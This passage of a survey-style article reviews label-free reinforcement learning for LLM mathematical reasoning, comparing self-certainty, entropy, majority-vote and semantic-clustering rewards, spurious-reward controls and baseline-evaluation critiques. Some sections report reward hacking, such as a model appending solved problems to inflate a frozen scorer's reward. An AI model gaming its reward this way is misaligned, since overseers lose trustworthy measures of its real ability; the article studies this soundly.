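| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 / 91.7 / 92.3 | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.8 / 71.4 / 72.3 | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6 | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 69.1 / 71.0 / 71.0 | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5 |

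On mathematics, Intuitor was two to four points behind GRPO for the two smallest models and level or ahead for the two largest. Part of the improvement came from learning to present an answer. Before training, the 1.5B model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, which explains its score of 0.2 per cent on primary-school arithmetic. *No Free Lunch* measured correctness and format separately for the 3B model on MATH500. After 20 updates, the number of correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289.

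Intuitor also learned faster than GRPO at first. After 10 updates, a sixth of the way through the run, the 3B model scored 61.8 per cent on MATH500 with Intuitor and 59.6 with GRPO. By the end, Intuitor's score had slipped to 61.2, while GRPO's had risen to 63.6.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the fast start to a reward that varies continuously and reflects the whole reasoning process. With an answer key, all the rollouts in a group of seven wrong ones get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Their self-certainty scores will almost always differ, so Intuitor can still learn from the group, but training then reinforces the wrong answer with the highest self-certainty.

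Independent results for Llama were weaker. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH with Intuitor and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Its MATH500 score rose only from 41.2 to 41.5 per cent, while GRPO with true answers raised it to 47.0. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average over 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 43.5 with Intuitor and to 43.8 with GRPO. Agarwal and colleagues had found a similar gap between Qwen and Llama with entropy rewards.

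### The transfer to programming

Training the 3B model on mathematics with Intuitor raised its LiveCodeBench score from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training it with GRPO lowered the score slightly. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that rewarding the whole answer generalises better than rewarding only the final result. But Intuitor's advantage on LiveCodeBench was large only for the two smallest Qwen models, and the two methods scored within a point of each other on the other four. Intuitor's lead on CRUXEval-O was more consistent, at about three to eight points on four of the six models.

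The LiveCodeBench result also depended on the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.005, the 3B model scored 15.3 per cent, but without the penalty it scored 8.1, below its starting point. MATH500 scores stayed between 59.8 and 61.8 across the four weights tested, so someone who tuned the penalty on mathematics alone could miss the loss on programming.

The Intuitor models tended to explain a solution in words before writing code, while the GRPO models usually went straight to the code. In some of the published examples, a GRPO model returned the unfilled template or refused to answer. The 3B model also returned the template for one problem before training, and continued to do so until at least update 20 of Intuitor training. It then attempted a solution, and its program was correct by update 40.

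Zhao and colleagues also trained the 3B model on 3,200 programming problems without running any tests. It scored 15.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench, the same as after training on mathematics, which suggests that the model mainly learned a general habit of working through a problem before answering.

Training with Intuitor before training with labels gave mixed results. One pass of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO brought the 3B model to 67.2 per cent on MATH500, against 64.4 for two passes of GRPO. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, which shares two authors with the Intuitor paper, found no such benefit on programming. GRPO reached 15.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench after 50 updates of self-certainty training, and 15.4 without them.

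### A fixed scorer and an updated one

Optimising against a fixed reward often teaches a model to exploit the reward's flaws. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues compared a run in which a frozen copy of the base model computed the self-certainty of each answer with one in which the model being trained computed it, as Intuitor normally does.

Around the 100th update, the model trained with the frozen scorer learned to append another, already solved problem to its answer. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. Predictable padding can raise average self-certainty, just as it can lower mean entropy. The run with the updated scorer stayed stable, and the researchers concluded that updating the scorer along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

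Results with a larger model suggest that updating the scorer is not enough to keep training stable. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Intuitor strengthened this tendency under the original settings, and the model's behaviour collapsed early in training. Simplifying the prompt, reducing the learning rate and sampling more rollouts restored stability. The prompt for the 3B model included an instruction to stop immediately after the final answer, which may have helped prevent the same behaviour.

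How the score is used also matters. When Zhao and colleagues differentiated self-certainty directly, as EM-FT does with entropy, accuracy rose and then collapsed.

After Intuitor training, self-certainty separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better than it did after GRPO, even though the model had become more confident overall. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* found the reverse on LiveCodeBench after 105 updates. Training raised self-certainty for right and wrong programs alike, which narrowed the gap between them.

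### Self-certainty against entropy minimisation

Zhao and colleagues expected a reward for low entropy to be dangerous for a weak model, because repetitive text has low entropy. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already repeated itself fairly often. The entropy reward made the repetition worse. After a few updates the model produced the same character whatever the prompt, whereas Intuitor improved the same model.

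The stronger Qwen2.5-3B did not fail as quickly. Over two passes through MATH, both rewards reached a similar peak accuracy. Accuracy then fell steadily under the entropy reward while answers grew longer, but stayed near its peak under Intuitor. The researchers concluded that self-certainty is the more robust signal.

The experiments also tested log-probability as a reward. The summed version quickly shortened the 3B model's answers, and the version divided by length made the 1.5B model's answers too long, as expected from how these rewards are calculated. Random rewards of 0 or 1 severely damaged the 3B model, so whether reinforcement learning on these questions helped depended on the reward.

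*No Free Lunch* repeated the comparison on MATH with similar settings, and its results only partly agree. On Qwen2.5-3B, training with the token-level entropy reward collapsed between updates 20 and 40, while training with self-certainty continued until update 80. On Qwen3-4B, however, the entropy reward raised the MATH500 score from 59.1 to 78.8 per cent, while self-certainty lowered it to 52.2.

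The entropy reward may have worked on Qwen3-4B in large part because it made answers shorter. The MATH500 test cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, and a smaller Qwen3 model sometimes found the right answer but kept checking it until it ran out of space. On AIME, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, Qwen3-4B ended below its starting score with both rewards. Which reward works better therefore seems to depend on the model and on how long answers are handled in the test.

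### How far the stability holds

The evidence that Intuitor does not collapse comes from short runs. One pass through MATH took 58 updates, and the comparison with entropy minimisation covered two passes, or about 116 updates. The training also used a cosine schedule, which shrinks the learning rate towards zero by the planned end of a run. Because the model barely changes in the last updates, it would keep its accuracy then even if the reward had stopped being useful, so the schedule may explain part of the plateau.

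In the *No Free Lunch* experiments, training Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty raised its MATH500 score from 52.4 to 58.3 per cent by update 20, but the score fell to 49.6 by update 60. Zhao and colleagues had reported 61.2 after 58 updates of the same base model on the same data. The replication used eight rollouts instead of seven and different training software, and other settings may have differed too. An exact replication is difficult because Zhao and colleagues give two values for the learning rate and two for the KL weight, with a tenfold difference in each case.

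They acknowledge that Intuitor is sensitive to its settings. On Qwen2.5-7B, performance rose briefly and then declined with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, while $1 \times 10^{-6}$ kept training stable. They also found that the method needs a model that already has enough relevant knowledge. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B started near zero on MATH and stayed there, probably because it could not follow the chat format. Incomplete questions could lead a model to repeat itself or to write more problem-like text instead of answers. When Lu and colleagues continued training with Intuitor, self-certainty kept rising while validation accuracy fell to zero on two of their three models.

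## Rewarding agreement among sampled answers

Majority voting had beaten self-certainty at choosing among answers to mathematics problems. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues showed in *TTRL* (2025) that it can also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. Two earlier methods used votes to make training data. In 2022, Huang and colleagues had a model write several solutions to each question, kept those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. In 2024, Prasad and colleagues introduced self-consistency preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the more consistent answer in each pair of its own answers.

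### Test-time reinforcement learning

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, training repeats four steps:

1. Sample 64 answers from the current model.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the 64 answers, and give each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
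4. Update the model with GRPO.

The next vote uses answers from the updated model, so the pseudo-label can change during training. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark, making 10 passes through MATH500, 30 through AMC and 80 through the much smaller AIME. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training, averaged over 16 samples per question.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
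|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

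Every model improved on the three mathematics benchmarks, except that Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME. Even Llama improved, though it had gained little from entropy rewards. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been through extensive reasoning training, rose from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent on AIME. In some runs with an unsuitable temperature or batch size, the model never settled on consistent answers.

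These scores show how well a model can adapt to a known set of questions, which is easier than improving on new ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on each benchmark did carry over to the others. Llama's gains seem to depend much more on training on the test questions. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran TTRL on 700 separate problems from MATH and then tested on MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 60.0 to 73.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain Zuo and colleagues had reported. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 48.9 to 50.3, compared with a gain of 15 points when it trained on MATH500 itself. The length of training also differed, so training on the test questions may not explain the whole gap.

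Part of the improvement was probably in how the model presented its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH500 problems right and 36.3 per cent of the medium ones. Since it did worse on the easier problems, it was probably failing at something other than mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training on those problems cut the average to 624. An answer cut off before its conclusion normally cannot match the majority answer, so the reward also favours finishing within the limit.

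### Doing better than the starting vote

If training only sharpened the model's answer distribution, every rollout would come to agree with the first pseudo-label, and accuracy could not exceed that of the starting model's majority vote. He and colleagues prove that training converges in this way if the majority answer to a question never changes and each update raises its probability.

TTRL went well past this supposed ceiling. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, its single answers scored, on average, over 20 points higher than a vote among 16 answers from the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its starting model's vote, among 64 answers, on every benchmark in the comparison. On MATH500, the 7B model's learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the same test questions with correct labels.

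The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on many questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to repeated voting, since a better model produces better pseudo-labels. But when a question's first pseudo-label is wrong, training on that question rewards the wrong answer, so the correction must come from something else, most plausibly training on other questions.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows that such help is possible. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the trajectory-level entropy reward on six MATH500 problems, one at a time, choosing problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. In each case the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. This improvement did not come from knowing the correct solution to the training problem. It could have come from a general habit, such as working in steps or stopping after the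 answer.

### Right rewards from a wrong label

Zuo and colleagues also explain why training worked on AIME, where most of the pseudo-labels were wrong. They distinguish label accuracy, the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct, from reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward as the correct label would give them. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, label accuracy was 37 per cent, but reward accuracy was 92 per cent.

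The difference arises because a wrong answer that differs from the pseudo-label correctly receives a reward of 0, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If all eight rollouts for a question are wrong and three of them share the most frequent answer, those three wrongly receive 1 and the other five rightly receive 0. Reward accuracy is then 5/8, even though label accuracy is zero.

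This effect is strong when wrong answers are scattered. On AIME, the starting model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6 per cent of its predictions. As training makes the answers converge, the effect disappears:

| Rollouts giving the winning wrong answer | Mean reward | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 5/8 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 3/8 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1/8 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

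The mean reward, which a researcher can see without labels, rises by exactly as much as the reward accuracy falls. In the last row every advantage is zero, so training on this question can no longer correct the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote in each round. Its remedy is to check answers with an external tool, so the training signal is no longer purely label-free. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this loop over longer training.

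Reward accuracy also makes the signal look better than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with 12.9 per cent of its AIME answers correct, so a reward of 0 for every rollout would have been about 87 per cent accurate and taught the model nothing. Voting was only slightly more accurate, at 92 per cent.

GRPO's advantages show more directly what the model learns. In the example with three matching wrong answers, all eight rollouts are wrong, so golden labels would give them the same reward and the model would not change. Majority voting gives the three matching answers an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. Lowering the probability of the five scattered errors may help a correct answer that was not among the eight. But the update also makes the most common error more likely, and the five "accurate" rewards add to this effect because they lower the group's mean reward, which raises the advantage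 of the matching answers.

The effect is weaker still when some rollouts are correct. If three rollouts share the winning wrong answer, two are correct and three give other wrong answers, the two correct rollouts also get −0.77, and reward accuracy drops to 3/8. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for this reason, that reducing many rollouts to one winner discards anything the minority answers could have contributed.

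Multiple-choice questions offer less protection from the start, because wrong answers are spread over only a few options. With four options, the most common answer always gets at least a quarter of the votes. This may be one reason why TTRL changed GPQA scores by only −1.4 to +4.9 points, though GPQA also requires specialist knowledge that voting cannot provide.

### What more samples can fix

A vote can be wrong because of an unlucky sample or because the model favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes for questions with only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one rollout is correct, $m$ the number of rollouts (an odd number, to avoid ties), and $\gamma$ a positive margin. Then

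$$\rho \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{vote wrong}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{vote wrong}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

With 65 rollouts, the pseudo-label is wrong at most 0.6 per cent of the time if the model is right 70 per cent of the time, but at least 99.4 per cent of the time if the model is right 30 per cent of the time. More rollouts make both outcomes more certain. When many answers are possible, a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes, but only if no wrong answer is more common.

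Detecting a model's preference for a wrong answer generally requires outside supervision, because a decisive vote for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore address only the sampling error, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is split. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) likewise requires strong agreement before treating an answer as correct, because weak majorities can amplify noise. Neither method protects against errors the model makes consistently.

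### Grouping answers by meaning

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang et al.) introduces Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), a label-free variant of GRPO that extends voting to free-text answers. EMPO samples a group of answers, clusters those with the same meaning, and rewards each answer according to its cluster's share of the group.

EMPO aims to lower semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over meanings instead of tokens. With $|c_j|$ answers in cluster $j$ and $G$ answers in the group,

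$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_j \frac{|c_j|}{G} \log \frac{|c_j|}{G}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G},$$

where $c(i)$ is the cluster that contains answer $i$. Two differently worded proofs of the same result count as agreement here, although their token probabilities may differ a great deal.

Suppose that six answers form clusters of 4, 1 and 1. The semantic entropy is 0.87 nats. Each answer in the large cluster receives a reward of 4/6, and each of the other two receives 1/6. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.71 for the four and −1.41 for the two. A majority vote would give rewards of 1 and 0 but the same advantages, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group.

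The two rewards differ when the losing clusters have unequal sizes. With clusters of 3, 2 and 1 answers, EMPO's advantages are +0.89, −0.45 and −1.79, so it penalises the second most common answer less than the rarest one. A majority vote gives +1 to the three answers in the largest cluster and −1 to the rest. With two clusters of three, EMPO leaves the model unchanged, whereas a majority vote has to break the tie and then reinforces the answer it picked. EMPO therefore penalises a correct answer that narrowly loses the vote less than a majority vote does, but it still pushes the model towards the largest cluster.

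Zhang and colleagues recognised that a model could earn high rewards by becoming confident in common wrong answers. They train only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold removes questions on which the model's answers are too scattered to trust, and the lower one removes questions on which its answers already agree. A question that the model answers confidently but wrongly before training can fall below the lower threshold, in which case EMPO does not train on it and so does not reinforce the error.

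For mathematics, EMPO trained models on 20,000 NuminaMath questions, sampling seven answers per question and using fixed rules to compare final answers. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 28.1 to 42.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 30.7 to 48.1 per cent for the 7B model. GRPO with ground-truth labels reached 42.0 and 46.8 per cent. Unlike TTRL, EMPO used training questions separate from the tests. Before EMPO training, the 7B model scored 64.8 per cent on MATH, partly because a system prompt helped it, while Zuo and colleagues measured 46.7 per cent on MATH500 for the same model. Much of TTRL's larger gain on MATH500 could therefore reflect a lower starting point.

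For free-form reasoning, the researchers used 18,000 questions from physics, economics, computer science and other fields, with 12 answers per question. They tested on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each cell below gives the MMLU-Pro score, then the GPQA score.

| Starting model | No training | Five worked examples in the prompt | GRPO with golden labels | EMPO |
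|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 / 11.2 | 35.3 / 13.8 | 35.2 / 17.1 | 34.1 / 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 / 15.9 | 46.8 / 23.5 | 54.5 / 33.8 | 50.1 / 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 / 30.6 | 51.4 / 33.2 | 59.6 / 35.6 | 58.8 / 35.3 |

EMPO scored close to labelled training in most cases, but four to five points lower on the 7B model. The 3B model's starting score on MMLU-Pro was lower than guessing among ten options would give, so the model was often failing to give a usable answer. For the 3B and 7B models, putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised MMLU-Pro scores by nearly as much as EMPO did, or more. For the 14B model, the examples produced a gain about 70 per cent as large as EMPO's. EMPO has the advantage of needing no worked examples, but most of the MMLU-Pro improvement is not evidence of better reasoning.

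The free-form version also relies on an outside checker, so in that sense it is not fully label-free. A separate 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with supervision to compare answers, decides which ones mean the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not supervision of the task, since the comparison model judges only whether two answers match, not whether either is right. Still, its quality mattered a great deal, and with a smaller comparison model, training often ended in reward hacking, where the reward rises without the intended improvement.

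Llama base models gave such inconsistent answers that EMPO training failed to converge. EMPO did work on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raising the mathematics average from 20.8 to 26.3 per cent, close to the 27.0 per cent that GRPO reached with labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer pairs in Qwen's pre-training data had already taught its base models to follow instructions.

They also measured how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers was correct. The trained model beat the base model with up to a few dozen samples, but with many more, the base model caught up and sometimes overtook it. GRPO with labels showed the same pattern. They concluded that both methods mainly make existing reasoning easier to elicit. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the skill in some form, but a user would rarely see it.

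### Changing who votes

When one model answers the same wording many times, all its answers reflect that model's habits and any misunderstanding the wording causes. Paraphrasing the question can change the misunderstanding, but not the model's habits. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), first called Co-Reward, uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to paraphrase each question. The model in training then answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

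If most rollouts answer 12 under the original wording and 15 under the paraphrase, rollouts from the original get a reward only for answering 15, and those from the paraphrase only for answering 12. An error that depends on one wording therefore gets little reward. If most rollouts answer 12 under both wordings, the reward favours 12 whether or not it is right.

The researchers also tested a version in which a slowly updated copy of the model casts the votes. This table compares results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH:

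| Source of the pseudo-label | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden labels | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Votes on the original questions | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Separate votes on originals and paraphrases | 80.2 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 15.6 |
| Votes exchanged between originals and paraphrases | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Votes by a slowly updated copy | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |

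Most of the GSM8K gain over ordinary voting came from adding the paraphrases as training questions. Exchanging the votes added about another point on MATH500 and AMC. On a different training set, DAPO-14k, the paraphrase method collapsed. The researchers suggest that MATH questions may allow more varied rewording.

The slowly updated copy kept training stable on both sets. Because the copy does the voting, a sudden change in the behaviour of the model in training cannot immediately change the pseudo-labels. Freezing the copy gave lower scores in most tests, which is consistent with the problems Zhao and colleagues had with a frozen scorer. But the copy starts out identical to the model in training, so it shares all its initial errors. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 16.4 per cent on AIME with this method and 24.6 per cent with golden labels.

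Using paraphrases also doesn't rule out answers that ignore the question. In one published example, a model trained by ordinary voting correctly worked out that a sum was 142 but then gave 0 as its final answer. A model that always ends with 0 would give matching answers to every paraphrase.

Using several models changes the voters more thoroughly. In Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback (RLCCF), Yuan and colleagues train four models from different developers together: Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model gives 16 answers per question, and all four train on the answer that wins the combined vote. Most of each model's training signal therefore comes from the other three.

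The vote weights each model's answers by the share of its 16 answers that match its most common one. Suppose one model gives the answer 12 nine times, two others give 15 six times each, and all remaining answers are scattered. An unweighted vote picks 15, by 12 votes to 9. With weights of 9/16 for the first model and 6/16 for each of the other two, the totals are 5.1 for the answer 12 and 4.5 for 15, so 12 wins. The weighting helps if the more self-consistent model is more often right, as Yuan and colleagues found on MATH500, but it also gives more influence to a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

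After training on 700 MATH problems, each model's average score on four benchmarks was 0.2 to 1.5 points higher with RLCCF than with TTRL applied to each model separately. The gap was larger for the four models' combined vote, whose accuracy rose from 48.7 to 50.9 per cent with RLCCF but fell to 48.1 with separate TTRL training, even though each model had improved individually. In one example, separate training made each model's answers more consistent, but the answers differed between models and the combined vote was wrong.

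Yuan and colleagues justify the method by assuming that each system's answers are scattered around the truth, shifted by that system's own bias. If the biases are independent and average to zero, adding more systems brings the average answer closer to the truth. They consider independence reasonable because the systems have different developers, designs and training data. But a vote selects the most common answer rather than the average, and models trained on overlapping web text could easily learn the same misconception. If all four confidently give the same wrong answer, the combined vote will reward it, as a single model's vote would.

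## Checking whether the label-free signal causes the gains

A model can score higher after label-free training for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. It may have learned to put its answer in the place the marking program reads it from, or the researchers may have tested the starting model badly and underestimated its score. One check is to repeat the training with a reward that carries no information about correctness and see how much of the gain remains.

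### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this check on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that showed many of the largest label-free gains. They trained it with GRPO for 300 updates on the same mathematics questions each time and changed only the rule that set the reward to 1 or 0.

| Answers that receive a reward of 1 | MATH500 after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
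| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the starting model's majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong majority vote | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Answers with something in the answer box | 63.2 | 13.8 |

The model's starting score was 49.4 per cent. For the wrong-vote run, the researchers kept only the questions on which the majority answer from 64 samples was wrong, then rewarded the model for repeating that answer. If they had tested only the majority-vote reward, they could have reported a 27-point gain without labels, without showing that random rewards raised the score by 21 points.

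The pattern did not hold for other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, including the wrong-vote reward. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from informative rewards but not from spurious ones. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. The 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues reported for Llama on MATH500 is therefore a poor predictor of TTRL's effect on a new model family.

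### Why a random reward can help

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning. Before this training, it did so in 65 per cent of its MATH500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those responses were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with the random reward eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6 per cent. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score to about 59 per cent, which is roughly half of the gain.

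Shao and colleagues tested this with a prompt that made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. They also withheld rewards from any response containing Python. The answer-box reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-vote reward helped as much as before on MATH500, so code can't explain all the gains. They suggest that many wrong majority answers are close to the right one, and that a response has to contain a readable answer before it can match any label. Less repetition may also have contributed.

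None of this explains how a random reward can favour one habit over another, since on average it should push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues traced the imbalance to clipping. GRPO often makes several updates on one batch of rollouts. Let $w$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout. Clipping blocks further upward pushes once $w$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and further downward pushes once it falls below $1-\epsilon$.

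With clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a token that started at a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Above that limit, only updates that lower its probability count. A token that started at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, because that would be a probability of 1.08. But if it drops below 0.72, only updates that raise its probability count. Clipping therefore favours tokens the model was already likely to write.

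When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced the steady rise in accuracy and code use over 650 updates. Individual runs went up or down by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two actions that have the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, did not.

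The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not identify the exact mechanism behind the gains. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept the headline figures but made clipping the main explanation. They also wrote that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Chen et al. (2026) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping under spurious rewards lowers the model's entropy, but that minimising entropy alone is not enough to improve performance. If entropy falls while accuracy rises during training, that is therefore only weak evidence that the lower entropy caused the gain.

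Another possibility is that Qwen models had seen the test questions during pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes these reinforcement-learning results unreliable. In one example, given the first 40 per cent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and solved it, while Llama-3.1-8B completed the text wrongly. The AIME results in *Spurious Rewards* are compatible with this explanation. On the 2024 contest, the random and wrong-vote rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On the 2025 contest, which postdates all the models' training data, every reward other than correct labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

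*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and claims to locate the layers where spurious training switches Qwen models to memorised answers. However, its tests treat questions that went from wrong to right as leaked, even if the model got them right because it switched to Python or started filling in the answer box. Chen et al. think spurious rewards can help even without contamination, so memorisation is probably one cause among several.

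### How good were the starting models?

If the prompt alone can change a model's score by 15 points, the score before training needs as much scrutiny as the score after it. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting scores in seven widely discussed papers with those in Qwen's official releases or in a standardised re-evaluation. Four of the seven papers concern label-free methods: RENT, Intuitor, the entropy-minimisation paper by Agarwal and colleagues, and the self-training study by Shafayat and colleagues. The others are *Spurious Rewards* and two papers on training with reference answers.

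The standardised MATH500 score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about 64 per cent, not 49.4. Relative to that baseline, the answer-box reward produced no gain, the random reward added six or seven points, and even correct labels added only about 14.

Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a second-hand summary of the critique, lists what allegedly went wrong in each case. RENT's starting model struggled with the answer format required for GSM8K, and it outscored the trained model when it used the usual answer box. Agarwal and colleagues sampled at too low a temperature. Intuitor's trained models did not beat the untrained models' official scores, which were obtained with worked examples in the prompt. The only complaint about the self-training study is that its starting scores were well below those seen elsewhere, which suggests, but does not prove, that the settings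 were mismatched.

Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model without examples against an untrained one with examples is not entirely fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. That seems right as a test of usefulness. A bigger problem is that they compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also have risen with better test settings. If the correct settings added 15 points both before and after training, the gain would be the same. Settling this requires testing both models under the same conditions, and Chandak and colleagues asked for published weights and individual outputs so that others could do so.

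Later responses partly support the critique. Shao and colleagues followed *Spurious Rewards* with a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, in which they maintained that their findings held across several prompts. But they also reported that putting a block of meaningless placeholder text before each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points, to 68.8 per cent, with no training at all. That score is two points below the random-reward run and higher than with any of the established prompts they tried.

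Prabhudesai and colleagues revised the RENT paper in June 2025, after the critique. The score table on their project page now starts from instruction-tuned models, which leaves Qwen little to gain on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct goes from 90.6 to 91.1 per cent. On MATH500 it still rises from 76.2 to 82.3. Llama-3.1-8B rises from 49.6 to 54.8, and Mistral-7B gains 11 points on GSM8K. These results are the best evidence against the view that label-free gains are peculiar to Qwen. He and colleagues, however, class RENT with TTRL as a method that adapts to the test questions themselves, so the gains may not carry over to new questions.

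### Format first, reasoning later

In the *No Free Lunch* experiments, Qwen2.5-3B's early improvement under self-certainty came almost entirely from learning the answer format. By update 40 the model was getting fewer problems right. The paper reports a fall from 291 to 235, but the breakdown in the same table adds up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones, so the paper seems to have swapped the two totals. If so, the real fall was 30 problems rather than 56.

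The paper explains both phases by a decline in transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which tend to appear where the model is uncertain what comes next and so become rarer when confidence is rewarded. At first this helps, because the model rechecks its reasoning less and gives its boxed answer before reaching the length limit. Later it hurts, because the model no longer revises its first idea.

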